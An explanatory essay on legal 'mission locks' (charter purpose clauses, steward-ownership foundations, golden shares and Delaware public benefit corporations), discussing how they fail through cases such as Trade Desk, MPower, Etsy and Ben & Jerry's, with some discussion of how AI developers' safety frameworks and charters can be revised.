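# Public benefit charters and steward-ownership foundations as locks on corporate missions

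## How a company's mission can be locked, and how the lock can be undone

A mission lock is a legal arrangement that makes a company's stated purpose hard for later owners or managers to change. Founders use one when they expect to sell the company, take outside money or die, and want it to keep printing an independent newspaper, for example, or developing artificial intelligence carefully, once they can no longer insist on it themselves. The German engineering group Bosch, the American clothing company Patagonia, the Guardian newspaper and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic all have mission locks, though these differ considerably in form and strength.

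### Who controls an ordinary company

Every company has a founding legal document, or charter, called the certificate of incorporation in the United States and the articles of association in Britain. The charter sets out what the company is for, usually in words so broad that they exclude nothing, and what votes its shares carry. A share normally gives its owner both a vote on company matters (voting rights) and a claim on profits and sale proceeds (economic rights). Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the managers. Shareholders can also put forward proposals and inspect the company's records. The Columbia Law Review essay *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* explains that standard theory relies on these powers to stop managers from running the company for their own benefit.

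Shareholders have a say over the charter too. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where Section 242 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a company change its "powers and purposes" like anything else in its charter. The directors must propose the amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock must approve it. Neither side can act alone, as the online textbook Open Casebook points out. But a majority large enough to pass the amendment can usually elect directors willing to propose it, so requiring both to consent protects the mission less than it appears to. The threshold is higher in Britain, where shareholders need at least 75% of the vote to amend the articles, according to the law firm Bates Wells' *Tony's Chocolonely's golden share model*.

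A founder's promise alone does not legally bind a company's later owners. In an invented example, the founder of Tarnwater has always sold water-testing kits at a price village clinics can afford, and has told staff, customers and journalists that this will never change. She retires and sells her shares to an investment fund, which has made no such promise. The fund elects its own directors, they hire a new chief executive, and the company doubles the price without anyone breaking a contract or a law.

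Spreading the shares among thousands of well-meaning people would not have helped much. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) sets out the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's explanation. A bidder offers more than the market price, intending to drop the mission and earn the money back. Each shareholder weighs the premium against the social harm, but discounts the harm by the chance that her own decision will bring it about, which is tiny in a widely held company. Suppose a Tarnwater shareholder would gain $200 by selling and puts the harm to the clinics at $1 million. If there is one chance in 100,000 that her shares tip the outcome, the harm counts for only $10 in her decision, so she sells. Others reason the same way, so the bidder can win even if most of them would rather have kept the mission. Directors who expect such a bid may raise prices first,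 to leave a bidder nothing to gain. Hart and Zingales add that directors often wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, in which case the mission can erode even without a bidder.

### Three kinds of lock

The simplest lock is a purpose clause in the company's charter, which *Beyond Ben & Jerry's*, a guide by the law firm Michelmores, recommends as a starting point. Since shareholders can amend a bare purpose clause like any other, founders often entrench it, which means making it harder to change than ordinary rules, for example by requiring a larger vote or a particular shareholder's consent. UnLtd's *Mission Locking*, a guide for British social ventures, mentions thresholds of 90% or even 100%. A 100% threshold gives every shareholder a veto, including any who would use it only to demand payment. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders can repeal a supermajority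 clause only by the same supermajority, so they cannot use a smaller vote to remove the threshold first. Delaware also offers the public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in the charter.

A founder can also leave the text as it is and give the controlling votes to a foundation or trust that cannot profit from dropping the purpose, and so has no financial reason to accept a bidder's premium. Bosch and Patagonia both work this way. The arrangement is usually called steward-ownership, meaning that people or bodies bound to the company's purpose hold the votes and cannot sell them for private gain. Cools and Bueken (2025), in *Steward Ownership and Other Hybrid Group Structures*, trace the term to the German Purpose Foundation and stress that it has no legal definition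 and corresponds to no single legal structure. Steward-ownership rests on two principles. The first is self-governance, which means that people closely connected with the company control it and can pass their votes only to others who will act as stewards. The second is that profits serve the purpose. Stewards may be paid for their work but receive no dividends, and the company reinvests or gives away most of its profits, although outside investors can receive a return, which is often capped.

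In *Beyond Ownership As Usual*, the management scholars Manelli, Pek and colleagues (2025) discuss the separation of control from economic rights and the asset lock, a rule that keeps shareholders from taking the company's resources for themselves. In their comparison, ordinary corporations and benefit corporations have neither feature. This is the main difference between a charter purpose and steward-ownership, since a purpose clause alone does not change who holds the votes or who is entitled to the money.

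The strength of the lock depends on how it is drafted. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all of the German optics company Carl Zeiss AG and its sister company Schott AG. According to Cools and Bueken, its charter forbids it to sell the shares or give up exclusive control unless a sale or new outside capital is necessary to save one of the companies. One body within the foundation votes the shares and another allocates the money, which is meant to keep the wish for a larger dividend from influencing the votes. A golden share is a lighter lock. Its holder can veto changes to the mission but, according to Bates Wells, typically has no claim on profits and no part in daily management. The Finnish software company Sharetribe adopted one in 2018. Manelli and colleagues report that an independent foundation holds the veto, working stewards hold votes without dividends, and founders and investors hold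 shares with returns but no votes. The company gradually uses its profits to buy out the investors at a price fixed in advance.

None of this guarantees a good purpose, because a steward-owned company may choose any purpose, social or not. Cools and Bueken warn that people have long used the same structures to save tax or to keep themselves in control. Oversight of the stewards is also a concern. In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen generally advocates foundation ownership but concedes that foundation boards answer to no profit-driven investors, and that enforcement by courts and regulators varies from country to country.

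The remaining kind of lock is a contract with an outsider. Before selling, Tarnwater's founder could have had the company agree with an association of clinics to cap its prices for ten years. The cap would still bind the company no matter who owned the shares. But a contract covers only what it lists, it expires, and the outsider can agree to release the company from it, perhaps for a payment.

### Five ways a lock fails

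Suppose Tarnwater's founder had taken advice. The charter says the company's purpose is to supply water tests at prices village clinics can afford, and only a two-thirds vote can change that clause. The board appoints a three-member mission committee, which must approve every price rise as consistent with the purpose. The fund then buys 55% of the votes.

The most direct way to undo the lock is to amend the text. The fund is about twelve percentage points short of two-thirds, and it can try to buy the rest from other shareholders. This kind of entrenchment makes an amendment more expensive but does not forbid it.

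If the other shareholders refuse to sell, the fund can escape the clause by merging the company or moving it to another jurisdiction. The advertising-technology company The Trade Desk had a charter that required 66⅔% of the votes to amend certain articles. In 2024 its board proposed converting it into a Nevada corporation, with a new charter inconsistent with some of those articles. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes, so the proposal was almost certain to win a simple majority but might not reach two-thirds. A shareholder sued. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti (2024), in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.*, held that a majority was enough because the supermajority clause governed amendments, and a conversion is not legally an amendment. He relied on independent legal significance, an old Delaware doctrine under which a step that one section of the corporation law permits remains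 valid even if it produces a result that another section would have blocked.

The case did not involve a social mission, but its reasoning would apply equally to Tarnwater's purpose clause. Fioravanti cites a precedent, a 1999 ruling that let United Parcel Service acquire what was in effect a new charter through a merger, without the supermajority that the old charter required for changes to a protected article. A founder who does not know these cases may well assume that a two-thirds requirement covers changes made by merger. Drafters can close this gap by naming mergers in the clause. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court gave effect to a clause covering changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", whereas a court in 1992 had found "or otherwise" too vague when the clause did not mention mergers. Delaware law extends a restriction on mergers to conversions for companies incorporated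 before August 2022, but a newer charter should name conversions expressly.

The fund may not need to change the charter, because it can replace the people who interpret the purpose. Its 55% stake elects the board, and the board appoints the mission committee, filling each seat with a former pricing executive as terms end. The founder could have let committee members choose their own successors, which would have prevented the fund, and everyone else, from replacing them. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard, in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, argue that "self-appointed mission guardians" can hurt both investors and the mission. Their only precedent is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which shows that the danger is real but is little evidence of how common it is.

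Even the original committee might reinterpret the purpose without changing its wording. It could decide that a clinic "can afford" a kit if a bank will lend it the money, or that a private clinic with a village address is a village clinic. Each ruling might be defensible, but ten of them could double the price. If directors make these judgments, a court is unlikely to intervene. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that under the business judgment rule, American courts do not second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest.

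Finally, the company may plainly breach its purpose, and those able to enforce that purpose may not act. To sue, a person needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. The clinics hold no shares and have signed no contract, so they probably lack standing. Shareholders may have it, but the largest shareholder is the fund. Who can sue also depends on the kind of organization. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* states that typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the duties of a nonprofit's board. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue its trustees, but a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries, depends on an enforcer appointed by its creator or a court.

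Only amendment and relocation leave a trace in the company's legal documents. In the other three cases, the clinics pay twice as much while Tarnwater's charter reads exactly as its founder wrote it. The mission drift that matters to the clinics is conduct moving away from the stated purpose, whether or not the text of the purpose changes. A company may also reword its purpose and carry on as before. Drift in the text is much easier to detect than drift in conduct, because somebody has to file a document. To detect drift in conduct, an observer needs to know what the company does and judge what the purpose requires, which people can disagree about in good faith.

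### Questions to put to any lock

The same questions apply to Bosch, Patagonia and an AI developer. Is the lock fixing a form of words, a distribution of votes or a particular practice? Who can change it, and how? Who chooses the decision-makers? Who can sue? Who gets the money, both in ordinary years and if the company drops its purpose? At Tarnwater, the lock fixes a form of words, which can be changed by two-thirds of the votes, or by a bare majority by way of Nevada. The fund chooses the directors and, through them, the committee. It is also the shareholder best placed to sue, and it collects most of the extra profit. Because the fund is the answer to nearly every question, how well the lock is drafted hardly matters.

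The commitments by AI developers that outsiders care about most usually sit outside the charter, in a safety framework, which is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, or a pause. The research organisation METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eight set conditions for halting development and all twelve provide for their own revision. Where the frameworks name someone to approve or review changes, it is generally someone inside the company, such as the board at the coding start-up Magic, an executive committee at the Emirati firm G42, or the chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft. Revisions are frequent. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and brought version 3.3 into effect on May 26, 2026; version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)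 followed six weeks later. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. A revision may tighten or loosen the rules. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but gives outsiders no veto. A developer can therefore normally rewrite its safety framework without amending its charter, and a mission lock affects the framework only if it gives someone power over the people who approve the revision.

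## Delaware public benefit corporations and the MPower ruling

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may promote the interests of employees, customers or the public only as a way to benefit shareholders. In 2013 the state's legislature created the public benefit corporation (PBC) for founders who wanted to give directors more freedom. Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law contain the rules specific to PBCs. Otherwise, PBCs follow the same rules as other Delaware corporations, including those for the election of directors by shareholders.

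### What the charter must contain and what directors must do

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a company's charter to identify it as a PBC in the heading and to name at least one specific public benefit in the purpose clause. The benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders. Tarnwater, the invented maker of water-testing kits, could name "water tests at prices village clinics can afford" or "better public health through clean water". A court might well accept either, but if Tarnwater names only the second, it can double its prices and spend some of the proceeds on a hospital wing. The law firm Cooley advises boards to define the benefit precisely, because directors can balance only interests that they have identified.

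The board's central duty is to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's named public benefit. Section 365(a) assigns no weights to these interests, so Tarnwater's board could meet the duty whether it raised prices by a fifth to pay a dividend or refused to.

The Code also makes it hard to show that directors got the balance wrong. Under the safe harbor in Section 365(b), a director satisfies her duties to the company and its shareholders if her decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so a director who would gain from a higher share price can still claim the protection.

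Even a director who fails to balance competing interests will rarely owe damages. Delaware companies may adopt a charter clause that frees directors from damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest counts as neither, unless the charter provides otherwise. The original law, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2013), required companies to opt in to this protection, but since 2020 it has applied unless they opt out.

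Directors owe none of these duties to the public. Under Section 365(b), they do not owe a person a duty merely because that person has an interest in the named benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If Tarnwater were a PBC with village clinics written into its purpose clause, the clinics would have no claim under the clause even if the price doubled. The subchapter also gives no enforcement role to the state attorney general, who can sue over the duties of a nonprofit's board.

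The clinics might not even learn how the company judged its own performance, because a PBC has to report on it only to shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require more. At least every two years, the company must give shareholders a statement of the board's objectives for promoting the benefit, the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board therefore chooses the standards and also judges the company against them. A charter or bylaw can require the company to publish the statement, issue it more often, or obtain an outside certification such as the B Corp label, which the nonprofit B Lab awards.

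The subchapter does not require a PBC to file the statement with the state, and it sets no penalty for failing to produce one. There seems to be no systematic count of how many Delaware PBCs comply. Making one would be difficult because there is no public register of statements, so a researcher cannot easily tell whether a PBC failed to produce a statement or kept it private.

### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and under Section 367 the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares are listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

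The two thresholds are very different for a large company. In a private company valued at $965 billion, 2% of the shares would be worth $19.3 billion. Few investors hold that much stock in one company, and those who do have a large financial interest in its profits. If the same company listed its shares at that valuation, $2 million of stock would be enough, or about 0.0002% of the company. A charity could own that much, as could forty employees with $50,000 each. The $2 million threshold is the lower of the two once a listed company is worth more than $100 million, so it applies to nearly every sizable listed company.

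The original 2013 act provided that holders above the threshold "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", meaning a suit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. A smaller holder could argue that she was still allowed to sue in her own name. The present text, which dates from 2020, bars "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" below the threshold. As in other derivative suits, plaintiffs must also have held shares when the disputed decision was made, so campaigners cannot buy shares afterwards to challenge it.

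### From nine-tenths to a bare majority

The 2013 act made it hard for a company to become a PBC and fairly hard to stop being one. An existing company could convert only with the approval of 90% of each class of its shares, including shares that normally carried no vote. Shareholders who had not voted in favour could demand an appraisal, in which the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, sets a fair value for their shares and the company pays it. A PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of each class, again including non-voting shares, to delete or alter its benefit clause.

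The same two-thirds rule applied to a merger in which shareholders would receive stock in a company that was not a PBC and lacked an identical benefit clause, evidently to prevent a majority from using a merger to escape the clause. Its wording covered mergers that paid shareholders in stock or other equity, but did not mention mergers that paid them in cash. A buyer with enough cash could therefore take over the whole company by the ordinary merger vote and then, as the only shareholder, vote to delete the clause.

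In 2015 the legislature lowered the vote required to become a PBC to two-thirds. In 2020 it repealed the special votes for becoming or ceasing to be a PBC, along with the special appraisal right. Section 363 now contains only a rule that nonprofit corporations without stock cannot merge with a PBC. Cooley presents the 2020 reform as making it easier to become a PBC, which it did, and many companies might never have adopted the form if nine-tenths of every class had to agree. The repeal also made it easier to stop being one. A benefit clause is now an ordinary part of the charter, and a majority of the outstanding voting stock can delete it once the board has proposed the change.

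In a company with 1,000 voting shares of a single class, the holders of 334 shares could have blocked the deletion under the 2013 rule. Today it takes 500. Under both rules, the threshold is a fraction of all outstanding stock, so shares that nobody votes count against the amendment. This gives the clause some accidental protection in a listed company with many inattentive shareholders, but none against a buyer who already holds a majority of the shares.

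### Making the clause harder to delete

A founder who wants stronger protection than the default must write it into the charter, usually as a supermajority clause. Section 242(b)(4), in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* subchapter, prevents any smaller vote from repealing such a clause. The version of Section 242 that took effect on August 1, 2026 changed only the rules for votes on the number of shares a company may issue, leaving this rule and the ordinary majority rule in place. Since the Code sets no special threshold for adopting a supermajority clause, a company can normally add one by a bare majority but will need the larger vote to remove it. It is therefore best for a founder to add the clause early, while she still holds most of the votes.

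A buyer may still acquire the required fraction, so a founder can also give a separate class of stock its own vote on the benefit clause. Section 242(b)(2) already gives every class a vote on certain amendments, such as those that adversely change the powers, preferences or special rights of its shares. Deleting a benefit clause would not ordinarily do that, because the clause states the company's purpose, so the charter must create the veto expressly. The veto is then itself a special right of the class, and other shareholders cannot remove it without that class's consent. The holder can be an outsider with no stake in the company's profits. Anthropic uses a separate class of stock in a related way, to let a trust elect directors.

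A merger or conversion can bypass either device, a weakness that Fioravanti's ruling on The Trade Desk exposed. The remedy of naming mergers in the clause comes from Chief Justice Veasey (1998), in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp.* Avatex, which was in poor financial health, had issued preferred stock, a class with special rights ahead of the common stock. It proposed to merge into Xetava, a shell it had created, which would then take the name Avatex. The business would have carried on, but the preferred shares would have become common shares and the charter that protected them would have disappeared. The preferred holders were to receive about 73% of the new common stock. They alleged that their shares held all of the company's value, so the remaining 27% was in effect a transfer from them to the common shareholders.

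The charter required the consent of two-thirds of one series of the preferred stock for any "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" that materially harmed that series. Avatex argued that the clause applied only if Avatex survived the merger with an amended charter, and in this merger it would disappear. Veasey rejected the argument because of the word "consolidation". In a consolidation, all the merging companies disappear into a new one and none of their charters survives, so the word would have no meaning if the clause covered only transactions that Avatex survived. The drafters must therefore have intended to cover at least some transactions that extinguished the company and its charter, and the preferred holders were entitled to their vote.

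The result depended on the clause's mention of mergers. In a case over Time's 1989 purchase of Warner Communications, the Court of Chancery had denied preferred holders a vote under a clause that did not mention mergers, and Veasey left that decision standing. Later judges have held drafters to this distinction. Fioravanti adds that a high vote requirement must be clear and unambiguous, so a founder cannot count on a court to fill a gap in her favour.

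The Avatex wording needs adapting for a benefit clause, because it protected a class of investors against harm to their own rights, and a mission holds no shares. A better trigger would be any merger, consolidation or conversion after which the surviving company lacks an identical benefit clause, which is close to the test in the repealed 2013 rule. Conversions matter more than they used to because, as Fioravanti recounts, until 2022 a Delaware company could convert into another kind of entity only if every shareholder agreed, including those without votes. By the time of his ruling in November 2024, a majority was enough.

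Even this would not stop a sale of the business itself. If Tarnwater sold its patents, factory and brand to an ordinary company, its charter would still commit it to affordable tests, but it would have none to sell. A founder who fears that outcome has to list asset sales as well. She also has to decide how much she is willing to obstruct, because a company in trouble may need any transaction on the list to survive.

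### MPower runs short of cash

MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, lends to international students so they can attend college in the United States. It had issued more than $600 million in loans, and its revenue was growing in late 2024. But its own lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025. An investment bank had been trying unsuccessfully since October to raise up to $100 million by selling new shares at more than $20 each.

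The rescue came from two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, which together held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock. On January 20 they offered $15 million. On January 30, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert the existing debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price later set at $2.25. MPower had sold shares at $15.50 in its previous financing round, in July 2021. The $109 million of debt converts into about 48 million shares at $2.25, compared with about 7 million at the 2021 price. Full conversion would raise the funds' share of the stock from roughly a quarter to nearly 85%.

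Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) took the facts in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* from the complaint, as a judge must at that stage. According to the complaint, the directors approved the term sheet on January 31 on a non-exclusive basis, with Tilden Park's two representatives abstaining. In February they appointed a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. MPower's own lawyer recommended a shareholder vote on the transaction, and the chief executive agreed, but one of Tilden Park's representatives objected.

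The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, and told Gordian to look for the same amount of money with much less dilution. It opened the company's records to interested parties on March 6 and asked for offers by March 15. A group of existing shareholders proposed to raise $20 million themselves, and Gordian turned them down. Shareholders with more than half of the stock then wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a shareholder vote.

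Along with shares, the funds obtained a governance agreement that entitled them to appoint seven directors, a majority of the board. The agreement also required their consent before MPower could issue stock, borrow, merge, change its corporate documents, hire or fire managers, or file for bankruptcy.

### The ruling of July 29, 2026

Shareholders with nearly 30% of the common stock sued the committee for breach of duty and the funds for aiding the breach. At an ordinary company, they could have relied on *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who sell control of a company must seek the best price reasonably available to its shareholders. Both sides accepted that the MPower financing was this kind of change of control, but they disagreed about whether *Revlon* applies to a PBC, which no Delaware court had decided.

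Cook separated two standards that earlier judges had conflated under the name Revlon. The standard of conduct sets out what directors must do, and the standard of review determines how closely a judge examines what they did. As a standard of conduct, Revlon requires directors to pursue the best price, and a director cannot pursue price alone while also balancing it against the interests of students and the public. Cook therefore held that PBC directors have no Revlon duty to maximise the sale price.

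The standard of review is harder to settle. When control changes hands, courts replace the deferential business judgment rule with enhanced scrutiny, because a sale can tempt even independent directors and their advisers to put other interests ahead of the shareholders'. Under enhanced scrutiny, the court examines whether the directors acted reasonably. Cook observed that these temptations remain when the company is a PBC. He suggested that a court might apply what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He left open whether such a test exists, because the plaintiffs lost under the safe harbor anyway.

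The plaintiffs' case failed on each condition. They conceded that the committee members were disinterested. They argued that the search for other offers was too thin, which was not a frivolous complaint about a company that had nine days to attract bidders. But Cook held that PBC directors must inform themselves about all three of the interests they balance, so a plaintiff who calls them uninformed has to allege a failure on all three. The complaint dealt only with price. The plaintiffs argued that the committee had done no balancing at all only in a later brief, and a brief cannot add facts to a complaint. They could have demanded the company's internal records before suing, but they had not. The remaining condition was that no person of sound judgment would approve the decision. Cook equated this with corporate waste, a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives,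 whereas MPower got cash it urgently needed.

Read literally, the requirement to allege all three failures would treat a board as informed if it carefully studied a sale's effect on students and the public but made almost no effort to find a better price. That result is odd, and it is not clear that Cook meant to go so far. A future court could limit the requirement to complaints that, like this one, ignore the other interests altogether.

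The claims against the funds failed along with those against the directors. Charter clauses that shield directors from damages do not protect those who help them breach a duty. Under the PBC safe harbor, however, a director who meets the conditions has legally satisfied her duties, so there is no breach for anyone else to have aided. A buyer of a PBC therefore has its own reason to want a careful committee. Cook dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot refile it.

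Lawyers disagree about how much of enhanced scrutiny can still apply. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, read the safe harbor as a statutory version of the business judgment rule. If they are right, a court that finds the directors informed and disinterested has almost nothing left to scrutinise. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Cook cites, likewise thought that the statute made Revlon inapplicable. Cook also cites a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and colleagues that suggests a middle position, in which judges defer to directors on how to divide value between shareholders and the public but still examine whether the directors made a reasonable effort to maximise total value. Suppose one bidder offers $100 million for MPower and would end student lending, while another offers $90 million and would continue it.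 On this view, a court would not question the board's choice of the lower bid, but it might ask whether the board had looked for a buyer willing to pay $100 million and continue lending.

### Permission without much compulsion

The ruling makes the form more useful to directors who want to protect a mission. Hart and Zingales worried partly that directors believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. A judge has now said that PBC directors have no such obligation, even in a sale, where the pressure is greatest. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) describes some practitioners' hope that the form can serve as a "sweet pill", a defence that lets a board refuse a higher bid from a buyer who will not support the mission. MPower did not test this directly, because nobody turned down more money for the students' sake. The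 support for the sweet pill comes from Cook's reasoning rather than the facts of the case.

The other reading is that the duty to balance is binding. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that often advises boards in takeovers, writes that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. This describes Section 365(a) correctly, but the duty is hard to enforce. A plaintiff needs enough stock to sue, and then has to show a conflict of interest, a failure to become informed or a plainly irrational decision. If she wins against directors with no conflict, the usual charter clause spares them from paying damages, though a court could still order them to act differently.

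Stockholders who own enough stock to sue may not want to raise the mission. The plaintiffs in MPower were far above the 2% threshold, and one of them was Educational Testing Service, a nonprofit that runs admissions tests many international students take. Yet their complaint was about price and dilution and did not address the deal's effect on students.

The duty probably does compel boards to keep a record. Cooley points out that MPower won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance, not because the company had shown that it balanced anything. Better-prepared plaintiffs will ask for the minutes first, so the firm tells boards to write down how they weighed each interest. This may help, since directors who must discuss the students at every major decision are less likely to forget them. It may also lead to a paragraph that lawyers draft in advance. A founder can ask for more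 in the charter, for example by requiring annual public reports or by making a failure to balance count as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. Both are optional under the statute.

The freedom to balance competing interests also lets directors give up control of the company. MPower's directors used the safe harbor to approve a deal that handed control to two lenders over the objections of shareholders with more than half of the stock. The deal may have been right for the mission too, since a student lender in default on its own debts can do little for students, and nothing in the ruling suggests that the lenders plan to stop the student loans. But if they convert their debt, they will hold nearly 85% of the stock and be able to appoint a majority of the board. Unless MPower's charter provides otherwise, they could then delete its public benefit without anyone else's consent.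 A clause requiring a two-thirds vote would not prevent this, and with a single class of stock neither would the statutory vote that Delaware repealed in 2020. A veto held by an independent outsider might, although lenders who are offering $20 million one day before the deadline are well placed to insist that the outsider give it up.

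## Etsy, Ben and Jerry's and xAI: protections dropped or contested

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, let a certification lapse. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's has spent years in court over a contract with its owner, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, gave up benefit corporation status without announcing it. All three cases are well known because something went wrong, so they illustrate how protections fail but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

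### Etsy lets its certification lapse

Etsy obtained B Corp certification in 2012 but never wrote its mission into its charter. Delaware had no benefit corporation law at the time, so a Delaware company could get the certification but not the legal form. *B Corporation*, by the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, an Etsy investor, supported certification by arguing that the best long-term steward of a marketplace is a company that creates value for everyone who uses it as well as for shareholders. Etsy listed on Nasdaq in April 2015, the second of more than 1,000 certified companies to go public. The Race to the Bottom's *The Curious Case of Etsy* pointed out that it listed as an ordinary Delaware corporation whose directors owed the ordinary duties.

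Posner (2015) quotes B Lab's rule that a certified Delaware company had to become a benefit corporation within four years of the state's law taking effect or two years of its first certification, whichever was later. For Etsy that meant August 2017, and about 80 other certified companies in Delaware faced the same choice that year. B Lab wanted the mission to survive new managers, investors and owners, which a label alone could not ensure. The rule was unpopular. In *B Corporations, at a crossroads* (Gunther, 2017), B Lab's side concedes that it was "the single biggest impediment" to the movement's growth but defends it as necessary.

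Etsy would have needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to convert, and by the spring of 2017 some shareholders had other priorities. The investment firm Black-and-White Capital suggested that Etsy explore a sale. On May 2 the company reported results below analysts' expectations and replaced Chad Dickerson, its chief executive of six years, with Josh Silverman, a board member. Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures, the firm that had argued for the label, became chairman, according to a Barron's report reproduced by the blog climateerinvest (2017). Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018) reports that two more investors, TPG and Dragoneer, then disclosed stakes of 4.3% and 3.7% and pressed Etsy to consider strategic alternatives. Etsy cut 230 jobs in 2017, 22% of its workforce.

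In November Silverman announced that Etsy would give up the certification and keep its corporate structure. EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure* quotes him explaining that converting was a "complicated, and untested process" for public companies. His explanation had some basis, since WSGR, the law firm that advised the first two major public companies to decide on conversion, dates that work to 2020 and 2021. But Etsy never asked its shareholders to vote on converting, so nobody knows whether they would have refused.

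The New York Times reported in November 2017 that Silverman had disbanded the team responsible for Etsy's social and environmental work. But Etsy had just published a new mission, "Keep Commerce Human", with a strategy and goals for its social impact, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its sellers' shipping. Its shares rose from $10.41 on the day after Dickerson's departure was announced to above $200 in early 2021, although the pandemic boom in online shopping explains much of the increase.

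That recovery supports the claim that the business needed new management and lower costs, but it is weaker support for dropping the certification, since a public benefit corporation can cut jobs too. NextBillion's *Etsy made mistakes* (2017) argued that social responsibility was not one of the company's mistakes. Etsy could drop its protection without breaking or amending anything, because the protection was an arrangement with an outsider that expired unless the company took a further step. By the time that step was due, different people were in charge.

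### What Unilever promised in 2000

In April 2000 the board of Ben & Jerry's approved an offer of $43.60 a share from the consumer goods group Unilever, which valued the deal at $326 million (Unilever, 2000). The merger agreement provided for an independent board to look after the social mission under Unilever's ownership. The agreement's wording is public because the co-founder Ben Cohen later attached it to a court declaration, *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022).

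Section 6.14 set up a board of eleven. Seven were "Class I" directors, who were independent of Unilever and nominated their own successors. Unilever chose one director, an outside firm called Meadowbrook Lane chose two, and the chief executive had the remaining seat. Unilever's American subsidiary Conopco, the only shareholder, had to elect whomever the Class I directors nominated and could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the class requested it in writing.

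Ben and Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could block a new product, a change in product standards, a piece of marketing or a trademark licence if a majority reasonably found that it would harm the essence of the brand. Unilever kept responsibility for finance and operations and made the final decision on the annual business plan. It also hired and fired the chief executive, who carried out the board's decisions, but had to consult a board committee in good faith first.

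The agreement also provided for charitable contributions of $1.1 million a year, rising with inflation and sales. After ten years, the payments would continue unless the work of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". The board decided how to divide the money between the foundation and other causes.

The agreement was harder to enforce than press reports suggested. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement, but Section 9.07 limited this right to clauses on matters such as staff benefits, job cuts, wages, the company's presence in Vermont and a venture fund. Individual directors could also sue over the appointment and removal of directors. Only the parties to the agreement could sue over the clauses on the social mission, the brand and the choice of chief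 executive. Those parties were Unilever's subsidiaries and Ben & Jerry's itself, which Unilever was about to own.

Unilever's lawyer apparently thought the structure would last. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), from the independent directors' side, quotes him as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

### From the West Bank to a new owner

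For two decades the directors seem to have used their powers without going to court. By their account, they kept a Vermont plant from closing and resisted cheaper ingredients. Then, in 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling trademark rights covering the area, without the board's consent. The directors sued in July and settled in December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to organisations chosen by the board chair, Anuradha Mittal. An amendment added payments of $2 million a year, for at least ten years, to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers.

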